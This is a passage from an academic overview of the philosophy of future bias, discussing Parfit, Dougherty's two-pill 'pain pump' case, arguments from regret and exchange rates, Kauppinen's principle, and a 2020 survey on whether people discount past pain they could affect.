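One might reply that the bias towards the near makes people act against their own interests, whereas future bias cannot, because nobody can move a pain into the past. Parfit answers that an attitude can be bad for someone without being irrational, as grief can. He also thinks future bias is bad for people. A person without it could enjoy remembering the best parts of her past and let herself forget most of the rest. She could not safely be so selective about the future, because she would fail to prevent the bad things she ignored.

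Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, separates the two biases differently. She thinks a preference can be rational or irrational only if the person could in principle form it by reflecting on the alternatives, which for pains means imagining them from the inside. She argues that no future-biased preference meets her conditions. If she is right, future bias needs no justification, and one can condemn the bias towards the near without condemning future bias. Phillips acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and that some readers may prefer to give up one of her assumptions.

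Tarsney uses his case of the extra shock against the rule-of-thumb defence. Suppose a person ignores past pain because it never matters to her choices. If it does matter in a case like this one, that reason no longer applies. She then needs to know how much past pain really counts, and she cannot learn that from a rule of thumb she adopted for other situations.

Followers of CDT think she should refuse the shock anyway, so for them the case is not an exception to the rule. A rule of thumb may also remain useful even if it would fail in a case as unusual as an alien abduction. But this only defends having the bias in ordinary life. If EDT is right about Tarsney's case, someone who understood that her bias was a rule of thumb would have no reason to follow it there.

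### The passage of time

If lack of influence does not justify future bias, perhaps the passage of time does. Some philosophers believe there is an objective fact about which events are present, and that this fact is always changing. Others think "now" works like "here" and merely picks out the speaker's position in time. Arthur Prior thought relief was evidence for the first view because, he argued, someone who says "Thank goodness that's over" is not thankful that the thing ended on a particular date, or that its end coincided with the remark.

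Pain matters because of what it is like when it is present. A future pain will eventually be present, but a past pain never will be again. Many people find this a natural reason to care more about future pain. But it is hard to explain how this reason differs from what it is meant to justify. Karhu points out that saying a pain will be present is just saying that it is in the future. When Hare asks people for a reason, they say that past pains are "gone forever" or that the future is "ahead of us", which only repeats that the past is past.

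Parfit looks for a better reason to mind past pain less than future pain. A future pain will get closer until the person is suffering it, while a past pain will only get further away. But "closer" seems to mean that at later moments the pain will be nearer to what is then the present. In the same sense, a past pain was nearer to the present at earlier moments, so Parfit asks where the asymmetry is. The idea that we move through time doesn't help either, because the only speed anyone can suggest is one second per second. He calls the supposed truth "curiously elusive" but allows that it may be too basic to explain. In that case, someone who minds past pain as much as future pain is making a mistake that no argument can correct.

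A few philosophers think that events lose some of their properties when they become past, so that a past pain is no longer painful. Miller replies that in that case people who ignore past pain are not biased, because even a temporally neutral person gives no weight to something that has no value.

Suppose, though, that the passage of time did justify future bias. Parfit argues that it could not justify caring *somewhat* less about past pain, because being past is not a matter of degree. Past pain would have to count for nothing, whether it was one's own or someone else's. But the passage of time would still give no reason to care less about an outcome merely because one cannot affect it. For example, it would not justify discounting future suffering in a galaxy that no signal from Earth will ever reach.

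### Changing places in time

Stories about time travel, like Podgorski's example of medieval surgery, also count against this justification. Miller expects a traveller to be indifferent between dental surgery tomorrow, before she leaves, and equally painful surgery three hundred years ago, after she arrives. Karhu describes the reverse case, in which someone suffered for ten hours in her youth and has since travelled to the fourteenth century. Her pain is now centuries in the future, but he thinks this would hardly make her care about it more. These reactions support Podgorski's suggestion that people care about the order of events in their own lives, not the date.

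Karhu uses this to propose a new connection between concern and causation. Suppose a woman learns that she will be vaporised in her sleep tonight and that, by pure chance, an exact duplicate will then appear in her bed. Many people would think this almost as bad as death. Suppose instead she learns that she is the duplicate, and that the woman whose life she seems to remember was vaporised last night. This would be unsettling, but it does not seem nearly as bad. Karhu suggests that self-interested concern requires causal dependence in one direction only, from a person now to later stages of her life.

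On this theory, what matters is that the person who will feel tomorrow's pain depends causally on the patient as she is today, whether or not the patient can prevent the pain. So the objection about inevitable pain does not refute the theory.

Karhu also has an argument that does not assume future bias. Surgeons transplant the two halves of a woman's brain into different bodies, and each half produces a person who seems to remember her life. Before the operation, the woman has reason to care about both survivors as she does about herself. Suppose each survivor should care just as much about the original woman. Then each survivor should also share the original woman's concern for the other survivor, and mind the other's pain about as much as her own. Karhu finds this absurd, and concludes that the survivors have less reason to care about the original woman than she has to care about them.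 He assumes that if someone should care fully about another person, she should give that person's interests about as much weight as the person herself should. He thinks denying this would be surprising but not impossible.

In its simplest form, Karhu's theory gives one's own past pain no weight. He also offers a milder form, which gives it less weight than future pain. Neither form is a reason to care less about other people's pasts, because the theory is only about self-interest. If the theory is correct, a causal asymmetry justifies caring less about one's own past, but not about everything one cannot affect.

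Time travel can also give people influence over the past. In one of Miller's cases, a woman vividly remembers three hours of painful dental surgery in her youth. She can go back with one device that will painlessly repair her younger self's teeth and another that will implant a false memory of the surgery. If she does, the surgery never took place, and her memory of it has always been false. She helps make the past what it was, without changing it. Her memories and her future will be the same whether or not she goes. Miller thinks she should go, but the woman would have no reason to if past pain did not matter.

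Another case tests for a higher weight on past pain. An experimenter offers someone one unit of pain tomorrow. If she accepts, he will travel back in time and give her five units of pain yesterday, and if she refuses, he will give her seven. She should accept if 5w + 1 is less than 7w, that is, if w is above 1/2. Miller would accept. Karhu, by contrast, says he would readily give himself seven hours of pain yesterday to avoid one hour still to come, even if he would otherwise have had no pain yesterday. This implies that he gives past pain a weight below 1/7 even when he can affect it.

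If lack of influence were the only reason to discount the past, the discount should disappear once people could affect it. Miller's reaction fits this prediction better than Karhu's does, and he cites survey evidence that influence weakens the bias without removing it.

Some people try to influence the past through prayer. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), Michael Dummett describes a father who hears on the radio that his son's ship sank in the Atlantic a few hours ago, leaving few survivors. He prays that his son was one of them. One objection is that the prayer is useless if the son has already drowned and unnecessary if he has survived. Dummett replies that similar reasoning would make it pointless to take shelter during an air raid, since one is either going to be killed or not.

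The father hopes that God foresaw his prayer and saved his son at the time, not that God will now undo a drowning. If God does answer such prayers, the prayer can affect whether the son survived, even though it came later. If not, the father is only expressing a hope about something he cannot affect. He may not know which is true, but it is hard to believe that how much he cares about his son depends on the answer. He would stop praying if he learned that his son had drowned, but he would still care about him.

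### What people owe to the past

Parfit thinks we can have desires about the past. He disagrees with philosophers who think that all desires are for things one could try to bring about. He imagines writing to a dying friend to ask her forgiveness after a quarrel. A week later, he doesn't know whether she is still alive. He wants the letter to reach her before she dies, and it makes no difference to this desire whether that has already happened or is still to come. He also says that, when reading Van Gogh's letters, he may want Van Gogh to have known how great his achievement was, though nobody can affect that now.

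Gratitude and promises need not be further examples of concern for the past, because a past event can give someone a reason to act now. Suppose a woman promised a dying friend that she would burn the friend's diaries unread. She can still decide whether to burn them, and she could care about keeping her word even if she gave no weight to how well the friend's life went. Similarly, a man who thanks his old schoolteacher is grateful for something long past, but the teacher enjoys the thanks now.

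These values are not additive, however. Burning the diaries is worth doing only because the friend asked for it, and would otherwise be vandalism. The past affects how good the burning is, but doesn't add a separate amount that the woman could multiply by w. The woman therefore needs to know what happened even if she doesn't care about past welfare for its own sake.

The wishes of the dead are a harder case. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them after Kafka's death. Some reasons to respect such a request concern its effects on living people, who may find it reassuring that others will carry out their wishes. But many people think there would be some reason to respect it even if nobody else would ever know, which seems to reflect concern for Kafka himself.

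George Pitcher argued that events after a person's death can be bad for him by making it true that he was badly off while he was alive, without causing any change in the past. Similarly, the war of 1914 to 1918 became the First World War only because there was a second. If Pitcher is right, how well Kafka's life went depends partly on Brod's decision to publish the manuscripts, although that decision had no causal influence on Kafka's life. An agent who gave no weight to outcomes he could not causally affect would ignore this harm, even though his own choice determined whether it occurred.

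### Other people's past pain

People seem to care more about the past pain of those they love than about their own. Parfit imagines being an exile who hears that his mother, far away and fatally ill, will suffer terribly for several months before she dies. He cannot help her or even send her a message. The next day he learns that the news was out of date, and that she has already suffered through those months and died. He thinks he would be hardly less distressed, although he is indifferent to his own past suffering.

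He would be less distressed if his mother were still alive and free of pain, since she would presumably be as indifferent to her past suffering as he is to his, and her attitude would affect his. But lack of influence cannot explain why he cares so much more about her past suffering than about his own, because he can affect neither.

Hare finds that his own concern varies with distance. Suppose his daughter is having her wisdom teeth removed, either on Wednesday with a weak anaesthetic or on Thursday with a stronger one. If he is at her bedside on Thursday morning while she sleeps, he hopes she had the more painful operation on Wednesday. If she is at a remote monastery and he will have no contact with her for two months, he hopes she will have the less painful operation on Thursday. He suggests that his hopes differ because her present condition is more vivid to him when she is near, and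 because he expects to talk to her soon, when she will be glad if the operation is over.

These attitudes can lead to circular preferences. Suppose Hare doesn't know which of two monasteries his daughter is in, so he goes to one and his wife to the other. He is better at calming their daughter before an operation, and his wife is better at comforting her afterwards. If she has had the more painful operation, he would prefer her to be far away, with his wife. If she is far away, he would prefer the less painful operation still to come. If it is still to come, he would prefer her to be near, with him. But if she is near, he would prefer her to have had the more painful operation already, which is where he started. Hare concludes that if rational preferences cannot be circular, he must give up at least one of these.

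If a father cared less about pain he could not affect, his preference between a past and a future operation for his daughter could depend on how far away she was. At her bedside, he can help ease future pain but not past pain, while from far away he can do nothing about either. Suppose the past operation causes 3 units of pain, the future one causes 2, and pain he cannot affect is multiplied by w = 0.5. When she is near, the past pain counts as 1.5 and the future pain as 2, so he would prefer the past operation. When she is far away, they count as 1.5 and 1, so he would prefer the future one. But because the future operation counts for half as much when she is far away, he would also have a reason to hope she was far away, although it would hurt her just as much. This is the same mistake as in Kment's example of Mary's button, where the agent counted an improvement for less because somebody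 else would cause it.

Karhu suspects that the distant case is a better guide to what people want for others, because when someone is close by, people may defer to what she wants for herself. He admits that in several surveys most people preferred a stranger's pain to be in the past, but he has another argument for neutrality about when other people's pain occurs. In his example, Amy had a painful five-hour operation yesterday, and Betty will have a painful four-hour operation later today. Tomorrow each will have another five-hour operation. A doctor has one dose of a drug that must be given now and will shorten tomorrow's operation by an hour for one of them.

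Karhu thinks almost everyone would give the drug to Amy, who will have suffered for ten hours in total, five of them already past, rather than to Betty, whose nine hours are all still to come. If the doctor counted only future pain, Betty would be worse off, because Amy has only five hours left. Giving priority to whoever is worse off is not additive, so past pain can change the doctor's choice even under CDT. If past pain has weight w, Amy's total is 5w + 5 and Betty's is 9, so Amy is worse off only if w is above 0.8.

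## Whether caring less about the past leads to bad choices

Future bias looks harmless because people can normally choose only between future experiences, and under orthodox CDT with additive values, the weight they give past experiences cancels out. In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) thinks the best objection to the bias towards the near is that people who have it live worse lives than they otherwise could. He argues that future bias also makes people's lives worse, but less directly, by interfering with other principles they use in planning.

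Before either operation, a future-biased patient would rather have two hours of pain on Thursday than four hours on Tuesday. On Wednesday, she hopes she has already had the four hours and doesn't have two hours still to come. There are three arguments that this reversal can leave her worse off.

### The patient and the two pills

Suppose Jones prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. If she has vanilla, a trader can get her to exchange it and a little money for strawberry, then swap the strawberry for chocolate, and the chocolate for her original vanilla. She ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money. Philosophers call someone like this a "money pump", and many take it as a sign that her preferences are irrational. In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Dougherty (2011) describes a patient who is a similar "pain pump".

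A patient enters hospital on Monday and is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course is a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday and a painful one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a single painful three-hour operation on Thursday. Any operation will leave her with amnesia for several days, so on Wednesday she will know the date but not whether she had surgery the day before.

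The patient is also risk-averse. In an even gamble, she will always accept a slightly worse average result to narrow the gap between the good outcome and the bad one. Many people who buy fire insurance are like this, since they know the insurer expects to profit. Dougherty supposes that the patient would accept one extra minute of expected pain to narrow the gap by an hour.

On Monday all her pain is still to come, five hours on the early course or three on the late one. The hospital offers her a pill called Help Early. It shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. The possible totals become 4 hours 31 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. Her expected pain rises by a minute, but the gap between the totals falls from two hours to one, so she takes the pill.

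By Wednesday, the four-hour operation is over if it happened at all. Suppose she gives it no weight. She now faces 31 minutes of pain if she is on the early course and 3 hours 31 minutes if she is on the late one, so she now hopes she is on the early course, which she feared on Monday. The hospital offers a second pill, Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes on the late one. The pill narrows the gap between the courses from three hours to two and leaves her expected pain unchanged, so she takes it as well. Together, the two pills add a minute to Thursday's pain on either course.

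She does this even if she knows from the start that the hospital will offer both pills. The table gives the minutes of pain still to come on each day, first for the early course and then for the late one.

| Pills she takes | Monday: early / late | Wednesday: early / late |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 / 180 | 60 / 180 |
| Help Early only | 271 / 211 | 31 / 211 |
| Help Late only | 330 / 150 | 90 / 150 |
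| Both | 301 / 181 | 61 / 181 |

On Monday she would most like to take only Help Early, and on Wednesday only Help Late. On both days she prefers to take the pill she is offered, whatever she does about the other one, but would rather take neither than both. Dougherty points out that her Monday self and her Wednesday self are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once she has taken Help Early, refusing Help Late leaves her with Help Early alone (the second row of the table), which is the outcome she likes least on Wednesday.

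The loss depends on the patient both being risk-averse and caring less about past pain. If she did not mind risk, she would refuse Help Early, because it adds to her expected pain. If she were risk-averse but temporally neutral, she would take Help Early and refuse Help Late, because she would still count Tuesday's pain and Help Late would widen the gap from one hour back to two.

With these hours, the example also works only if the patient gives past pain a fairly low weight, w. After Help Early, the early course counts as 240w + 31 minutes of pain and the late course as 211, and Help Late narrows the gap only if w is below 5/8. But one could choose other hours and pills to make the example work for any weight below 1.

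Tuesday's pain matters because her risk aversion makes her values non-additive. How much she minds another half-hour on Thursday depends on how much other pain she counts in the same outcome. None of this requires her to influence the past, or her choice to be evidence about it.

### Where the fault might lie

Dougherty does not claim to know which of the patient's attitudes is at fault, or even that either is. Perhaps her only problem is that she cannot avoid the loss by committing herself on Monday to refusing Wednesday's pill. He replies that Jones could also avoid her loss if she could commit herself in advance, so anyone who accepts this excuse must give up the usual argument against circular preferences.

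Another defence is that a person's preferences at different times need not agree. A young liberal who foresees becoming conservative in middle age need not be irrational. But the middle-aged conservative has given up her earlier views, whereas the patient thinks, on both Monday and Wednesday, that each day's preferences are right for that day. Dougherty thinks an agent who endorses both sets of preferences should be able to act on them without defeating herself. He concedes that this is less convincing if the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday are different agents.

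Greene blames the patient's risk aversion. Economists usually explain risk aversion about money by saying that each extra dollar is worth less than the last, so $20 is less than twice as good as $10. Greene sees no reason to think pain works this way, since two units of felt pain are twice as bad as one. So the patient must be averse to risk in the experiences themselves. Lara Buchak's theory allows for this, but it departs from standard decision theory.

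If pain gets harder to bear the longer it lasts, the patient has a reason to refuse Help Early, not to take it, because the pill might lengthen a three-hour operation and the only operation it could shorten lasts one hour. To want the pill, she has to think that Thursday's pain is worse because of a separate operation two days earlier that she will not remember. Some people may care about their lifetime total of pain in this way, but that attitude is less familiar than wanting to insure one's house.

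The fault could also lie in the combination of future bias and risk aversion. Jones's circular preferences are irrational in this way, since each is unobjectionable by itself and only the set is irrational. Dougherty worries that the patient's case is different, because everyone can see what is wrong with circular preferences, but nobody has a similar sense that future bias and risk aversion clash. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* (2023) defends this option anyway. According to the paper, a preference deserves criticism only if it typically causes trouble, and future bias causes no trouble of this kind for people who are not strongly risk averse.

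The same paper reports a survey that put Dougherty's case to 100 philosophy students, 75 of whom passed the comprehension checks. Of those who passed, 37 took the first pill, 34 took the second, and 19 took both. If the two choices were unrelated, about 17 should have taken both, so the students showed no sign of instinctively avoiding the combination. But the second pill is a poor test of future bias, because a future-biased person who doesn't mind risk has no reason to take or refuse it.

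### Planning to avoid regret

The second argument does not assume risk aversion. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argue that future bias leads people who want to avoid regret, in Kauppinen's thin sense of wishing they had chosen otherwise, to plan badly. They assume a principle called Weak No Regrets, which says that someone with full and accurate information about her options may rationally avoid one she knows she will regret in favour of one she knows she will never regret.

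Greene had earlier defended a stronger version, on which failing to avoid the regret is irrational. One of his examples is Lucy, who now prefers steak to lobster but knows she will prefer lobster on a cruise in March. She has to choose her meals for the cruise now, and it seems clear that she should choose lobster.

Suppose Jack wins a free dinner on Monday morning and can have it on any night in the coming week. He would enjoy it equally on any night. If he goes on Monday, by Tuesday he will wish the dinner were still ahead of him and regret his choice. He can avoid this regret only by choosing the last night, because once it has passed, every other dinner he could have chosen would be over too. If there is no deadline, and the restaurant asks him each day whether he would like to come tomorrow, he will keep saying no and may never have the dinner. By contrast, a future-biased patient who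 could choose the day of an unavoidable, painful operation would want the earliest, since on any other plan she would spend some days wishing it were over.

Billy, who gives past pleasures no weight, seems to fare worse. He can have ten cookies now or a morsel of cookie later. If he eats the ten, he will regret it until the time for the morsel has passed, and then he will be indifferent. If he waits for the morsel, Greene says, he will never regret it. Billy may therefore give up a large pleasure for a tiny one.

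Greene thinks Billy would face the same problem if he gave past pleasures half weight. He would regret having three cookies now instead of two later, because three past cookies would count as only 1.5. This is true, but he would also regret waiting, because once both dates had passed, the three cookies he gave up would count as 1.5 and the two he ate as 1. Neither option is free of regret, so Weak No Regrets does not apply. Greene recognises that people who discount the past more and more as it recedes can avoid the problem this way, but so can people who give it any fixed weight above zero. Jack's problem, by contrast, arises at every weight below 1.

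Even at a weight of zero, Billy will regret choosing the morsel, but only during the few minutes when he could have been eating the ten cookies. Greene and Sullivan could say that such a short regret does not count. But then they would have to explain why Jack's regret, which lasts a week at most, does count.

In *Future Bias and Regret*, Bnefsi objects that Jack's regret ends when the offer does, and that people may plan around lasting regrets but not passing ones. A diner who avoided every passing regret would never try a new dish. Bnefsi also argues that Billy, in Greene and Sullivan's version, will regret eating the single cookie no matter when he schedules it, because he could have scheduled it later. On Bnefsi's view, someone who cannot avoid regret should choose the option they will regret least, which for Billy is the larger number of cookies.

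Bnefsi's rule about passing regrets seems too strict. If all seven nights are equally good, even a few days of regret would be a reasonable tie-breaker. But then Jack does nothing wrong by choosing the last night, since he gives up nothing. According to Bnefsi, earlier critics of the argument, Dale Dorsey and Christian Tarsney, also questioned either whether the planning is irrational or whether avoiding regret is always permissible.

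When waiting does make someone worse off, as it does Billy, or Jack if he never eats, the principle becomes doubtful. Lucy should choose lobster because she will enjoy it more at sea, but Jack's preference on Tuesday for a later dinner is no evidence of how much he would enjoy it. A future-biased person can foresee that she will wish a pleasure were still to come and decide that this is no reason to give it up.

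### Whether a pleasure should keep its price

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives an argument that relies on neither risk aversion nor a dislike of regret. It concerns trades between experiences and other goods, such as money or a tidy garden. His main character, Victoria, gives five hours of past pleasure or pain the same weight as one hour of it in the future, so her w is 1/5.

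Victoria is deciding whether to spend an hour the next day sunbathing or mowing the lawn. An orderly lawn is worth 15 to her, an hour of mowing −10 and an hour of sunbathing 10. Mowing is therefore worth 5 overall, so she chooses to sunbathe. Once the hour is over, she gives the experience a fifth of the weight she gave it before. The sunbathing now counts for 2, and mowing would have counted for −2. The lawn would still be worth 15, so mowing would have been worth 13 overall. She now wishes she had mowed, although the sunbathing was as pleasant as she expected and she values the lawn no more than before.

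Her discount can also affect what she does. She volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank and decides that five unpleasant hours would be a fair contribution. Once she has worked them, they count as only one future hour, so she thinks she still owes four. After four more, her nine hours count as 1.8, and she owes another 3.2. If she keeps reasoning this way, her total approaches 25 hours. Later she eats at a restaurant that asks customers to pay what the meal is worth to them. Before eating she would have paid $50 for 50 minutes of pleasure, but afterwards she pays $10.

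Dougherty thinks Victoria should settle on one exchange rate and keep to it. Spending a dollar now leaves her with one less later, and her later self is just as much her as her present self. She should therefore make trades she can approve of throughout her life. He thinks most people already do this. For example, someone who enjoyed a lie-in at the weekend does not decide on Monday that she should have done the chores instead, just because the lie-in is over.

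If he is right about this, a short argument rules out future bias. Suppose Victoria is indifferent between keeping a dollar and spending it on a minute of future pleasure. With a fixed exchange rate, she must also be indifferent between keeping the dollar and having spent it on a minute of past pleasure. If her indifference is transitive, she must be indifferent between the past minute and the future one. So she cannot trade pleasure for money at a neutral rate and still prefer future pleasure to past pleasure, just as she could not value a dollar and a euro at 100 yen each and still prefer the euro.

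A defender of future bias will reject the fixed rate because she finds it natural that a meal still to come is worth more. Dougherty accepts that she could reasonably do so. He only asks readers to judge Victoria's trades without thinking about Parfit's operations, and says that anyone who finds the trades irrational should become less confident in future bias. He hopes that several arguments of this kind will make a stronger case together. Podgorski, who surveyed the debate in 2025, is less hopeful and finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides.

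The argument is weaker if two of Victoria's mistakes have a source other than future bias, as they may. She owes the river a certain sacrifice, and how much she has sacrificed depends on how unpleasant the work was, not on how much she minds it now. Dougherty stipulates that she measures her sacrifice by her present preferences, but a future-biased person need not do that. She can care little about the five hours of work now and still admit that they were bad. Likewise, she can pay the restaurant according to how good the meal was. This reply does not apply to the sunbathing case, where her only mistake, if it is one, is in what she now wishes she had done.

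### Acting on a value

Kauppinen agrees that people like Jack and Victoria go wrong, but he thinks future bias is irrational only when it guides action, that is, when it helps to explain a choice. He defends a principle he calls Only Action Fixes Utility. Under this principle, if someone acts on the utility she assigns to an outcome, she must assign it the same utility whenever it bears on her choices or attitudes, unless she learns something new about the outcome. If she has never acted on it and never will, she may assign the outcome different utilities at different times, at least for pleasures and pains.

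Parfit's patient has no say over his operation, so he may hope that he has already had the longer one. Suppose instead that on Monday a patient chooses two hours of surgery on Thursday over four hours on Tuesday. Kauppinen thinks that on Wednesday she may be sorry that the surgery isn't over yet, but should not wish she had chosen Tuesday. If a nurse then tells her that the surgeons have already operated because of a clerical error, her choice made no difference, and she may be relieved.

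The principle deals directly with Jack and Victoria. Jack chose Monday because of how good the dinner would be, so on Tuesday he must still value it as highly as before, and he has nothing to regret. The same goes for Billy and his cookies. Victoria must still value the sunbathing at 10 and the meal at $50, and count all five hours of clearing rubbish. The principle fixes her exchange rate for whatever she has traded, but not for pleasures and pains that simply happen to her. Dougherty's transitivity argument requires a fixed rate for these as well, and Kauppinen denies that there is one.

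Kauppinen does not work through the two pills, but his principle seems to handle them too. The patient took Help Early because Tuesday's four hours made the early course the worse one. Although she did not choose those hours, she has acted on their disvalue, so she must still count them on Wednesday. The totals for the two courses are then 271 and 211 minutes, and Help Late would widen the gap, so she refuses it.

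The principle may seem ad hoc, as if it were chosen to fit the stronger intuition in each case. Kauppinen answers that the critics' own reasons support it. Dougherty objected to inconsistent preferences because they cause problems when people act, and a preference nobody acts on causes none. Kauppinen also notes that most people are already neutral about the timing of their own conduct. Few would rather have done something shameful yesterday than do something less shameful tomorrow. Pleasures and pains, by contrast, happen to us, and he sees no reason why people need consistent preferences about them when they have made no choice, even if the bias is arbitrary, like a preference for chocolate ice cream over peppermint.

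One consequence is that who made the choice matters. A patient who believes her mother picked Thursday for her operation may wish her mother had picked Tuesday, but may lose that wish if she learns that she picked Thursday herself. Kauppinen does not find this odd, because people already feel differently about money they earned and money their mother gave them.

A harder case for him is a patient who gets no pill on Monday. On Wednesday morning she hopes she is on the early course, because that would leave her only an hour of pain. That afternoon the hospital unexpectedly offers her Help Late. If she takes it because Tuesday's pain no longer matters to her, her choice rests on giving that pain no disvalue. The principle would then require her to have given it none on Monday, when it might still have been ahead of her. She could hardly have done that, so she has to count the pain in full now,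 which makes the early course the worse one.

So the offer reverses what she ought to hope for, even though it tells her nothing new about the pain. Taken literally, the principle implies that even her hope that morning was a mistake, because she was later going to act on the value of that pain, though she couldn't have known this. Kauppinen could reply that only the choices she expects to make should count. Her hope that morning would then not be a mistake, but the offer would still reverse what she ought to hope for.

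### Discounting by influence instead of date

The three arguments concern people who discount the past. An agent that discounted what it cannot affect would sometimes behave differently. Even on Monday, Dougherty's patient cannot affect Tuesday's operation, because the hospital has already settled her course and the pills act only on Thursday's pain. If she gives no weight to what she cannot affect, she ignores Tuesday's four hours on both Monday and Wednesday, and each time compares 60 minutes of pain on Thursday with 180. She refuses Help Early, which would widen that gap, and takes Help Late, so she avoids the certain loss.

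She escapes only because she never had any influence over Tuesday's pain. Suppose that on Monday the hospital had also offered her an anaesthetic for Tuesday, at a price she was unwilling to pay. She would then have counted Tuesday's pain on Monday, when she could influence it, and ignored it on Wednesday, when she could not. As a result, she would have taken both pills.

Jack's regret also depends on what he could still change. If bookings are binding, then on Tuesday he can't affect either a dinner booked for Saturday or one he ate on Monday, so he discounts both equally and has nothing to regret. If he could still cancel Saturday's dinner, it would count in full, and he would wish he had booked it.

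Victoria would do worse by discounting what she cannot affect. Suppose she books a meal for next week and cannot cancel it. The meal is worth $50 to her while she is deciding, but only $10 once the booking is final, even though she still expects to enjoy it just as much. With ordinary future bias, she would not value the meal less until after she had eaten it.

In all these cases, the problem arises because a weight changes while the agent is still making plans. The agent can never affect suffering in a galaxy that was always too far away for a signal to reach, so a low weight on that suffering need never change. The three arguments are therefore no reason to raise it.

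## How people's concern changes when they can affect the past

Philosophers disagree about what people would do if they could affect the past. Dorsey thinks few would accept a less painful operation today to undo a worse one yesterday, whereas Miller would accept some pain tomorrow to have had less yesterday. Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney asked a larger group in their 2020 survey, *Future bias in action*. They used the case of the Predictors, the aliens who give a person fewer past shocks if she accepts one more.

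### What the explanations predict

The survey compared three explanations of future bias, two of which are versions of the practical irrelevance explanation. According to the fixed-adaptation version, people evolved an inflexible tendency to mind past pain less than future pain, because their ancestors gained nothing by minding past pain. Latham and colleagues compare this tendency to the human distaste for grass, which presumably evolved because grass has little food value for people. Grass would taste no better to someone who thought it nourishing, and on this version past pain would likewise still matter little to someone who thought she could affect it.

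According to the other version, people care less about anything they believe they cannot affect, and the past is only the most familiar example. If so, people who come to believe they can affect the past would care more about it. The bias would disappear if they fully accepted that belief and the bias had no other cause.

The third explanation is that people believe time passes. If it is correct, people's concern about past shocks should not depend on whether they can influence them, because the shocks recede either way. Nor should their concern depend on the number of past shocks, if Parfit is right that being past is not a matter of degree.

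| Source of the bias | If people can affect the past | If the past holds much more pain | What people would do, compared with what they think better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adaptation | Same bias | Less bias | More bias in what they would do |
| Beliefs about influence | Less bias | Less bias | No difference |
| Belief that time passes | Same bias | Same bias | No clear prediction |

The last column depends on whether people approve of their own bias. A fixed bias could persist in people who disapproved of it, just as many people crave fatty food without thinking they should eat so much of it. People who discounted the past because they thought they couldn't affect it would have a reason for their bias, and would probably approve of it.

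### The survey

Latham and colleagues recruited 1,462 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 50 cents each. They excluded 142 people who did not answer the questions properly and 577 who failed a check on the story, which left 743.

Each person read one of eight versions. In four of them, the Predictors could travel in time, so the person's choice about a final shock affected how many shocks she had already received. In the other four, the Predictors had randomly assigned the person to one of two schedules, and she could only hope for one or the other.

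Half of the versions compared 10,000 past shocks and one to come with 10,001 past shocks and none to come, so the totals were equal. In the rest, the second option had 10,100 past shocks, 99 more in total than the first. Some people said what they would choose or hope for, and others said which option was better. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers meant a stronger preference for having all the shocks in the past. The table gives the average answer in each version and the percentage of people who answered above 4.

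| Question | Totals | Can affect the past | Cannot affect the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they would choose or hope for | Equal | 4.42 (60%) | 5.43 (76%) |
| What they would choose or hope for | Unequal | 4.31 (60%) | 4.73 (69%) |
| Which option is better | Equal | 4.78 (65%) | 5.66 (84%) |
| Which option is better | Unequal | 3.49 (40%) | 4.48 (66%) |

People showed less future bias when they could affect the past. The average answer was 4.25 in the versions with a choice and 5.07 in those without (F(1, 735) = 32.06, p < 0.001). Latham and colleagues do not give an effect size, but the difference is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. Making the totals unequal had almost the same effect (F(1, 735) = 31.46, p < 0.001). We would not expect either result if the bias came only from a belief that time passes. The first result also counts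 against the view that the bias is a fixed adaptation.

But the bias did not disappear. When people could spare themselves a hundred past shocks by accepting one future shock, 60 per cent still said they would refuse. If they meant it and believed the scenario, they gave each past shock less than a hundredth of the weight of a future one. So Dorsey was wrong that influence makes little difference, and Kauppinen was wrong that people's intuitions are temporally neutral when they actively choose between pleasures and pains.

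Fewer people, 40 per cent, thought refusing was the better choice, while 53 per cent thought accepting was better. Across all the versions with unequal totals, people were more future-biased about what they would do than about what was better (p = 0.009), as the fixed-adaptation version predicts. When the totals were equal, the difference was not significant. Latham and colleagues suggest that some people see the case for having fewer shocks overall but still expect to shrink from the next one.

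### How far to trust the result

Readers may not have accepted the premise. People who have never been able to affect the past may still think of it as fixed, even after reading a story about aliens. In principle, though, a temporally neutral person would accept the shock if they thought the time-travel story had just over a 1 per cent chance of being true. People who refused after thinking it through must have either dismissed the premise almost entirely or cared much less about the past.

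The numbers may also have exaggerated the bias. Adding a hundred shocks to 10,000 may seem to make hardly any difference, while the difference between one shock and none is easy to imagine. Someone who judged the amounts this way might refuse even if they didn't care when the shocks happened. A version with one past shock or a hundred, and no earlier shocks, would avoid this problem.

Another difficulty is that everyone who could affect the past was also making a choice, while everyone else was only hoping. Perhaps people add up the totals more carefully when they have to choose. Tarsney's original case could have tested this, because in it people choose but the Predictors cannot travel in time. If people had been just as willing to accept the shock there, influence over the past would not explain the result.

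The versions without a choice raise a deeper problem for the idea that people discount whatever they believe they cannot affect. People in those versions, like Parfit's prisoners, could affect neither the past shocks nor the coming one, yet the bias was strongest there. Latham and colleagues propose a further study of cases in which people cannot affect the future, but these versions already come close to that. One could reply that people habitually treat the future as something they can influence, even when a story rules it out. They would then be following a general rule of thumb about the future rather than responding to what they believe about each event.

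The study excluded almost half of the people it recruited, which makes the remaining sample less representative. The check was a question about the total number of shocks, so it may have removed people who paid no attention to past ones. Removing them could have made the bias look weaker than it is, but would not obviously explain the difference between the versions with and without a choice.

### How much past pain people accept

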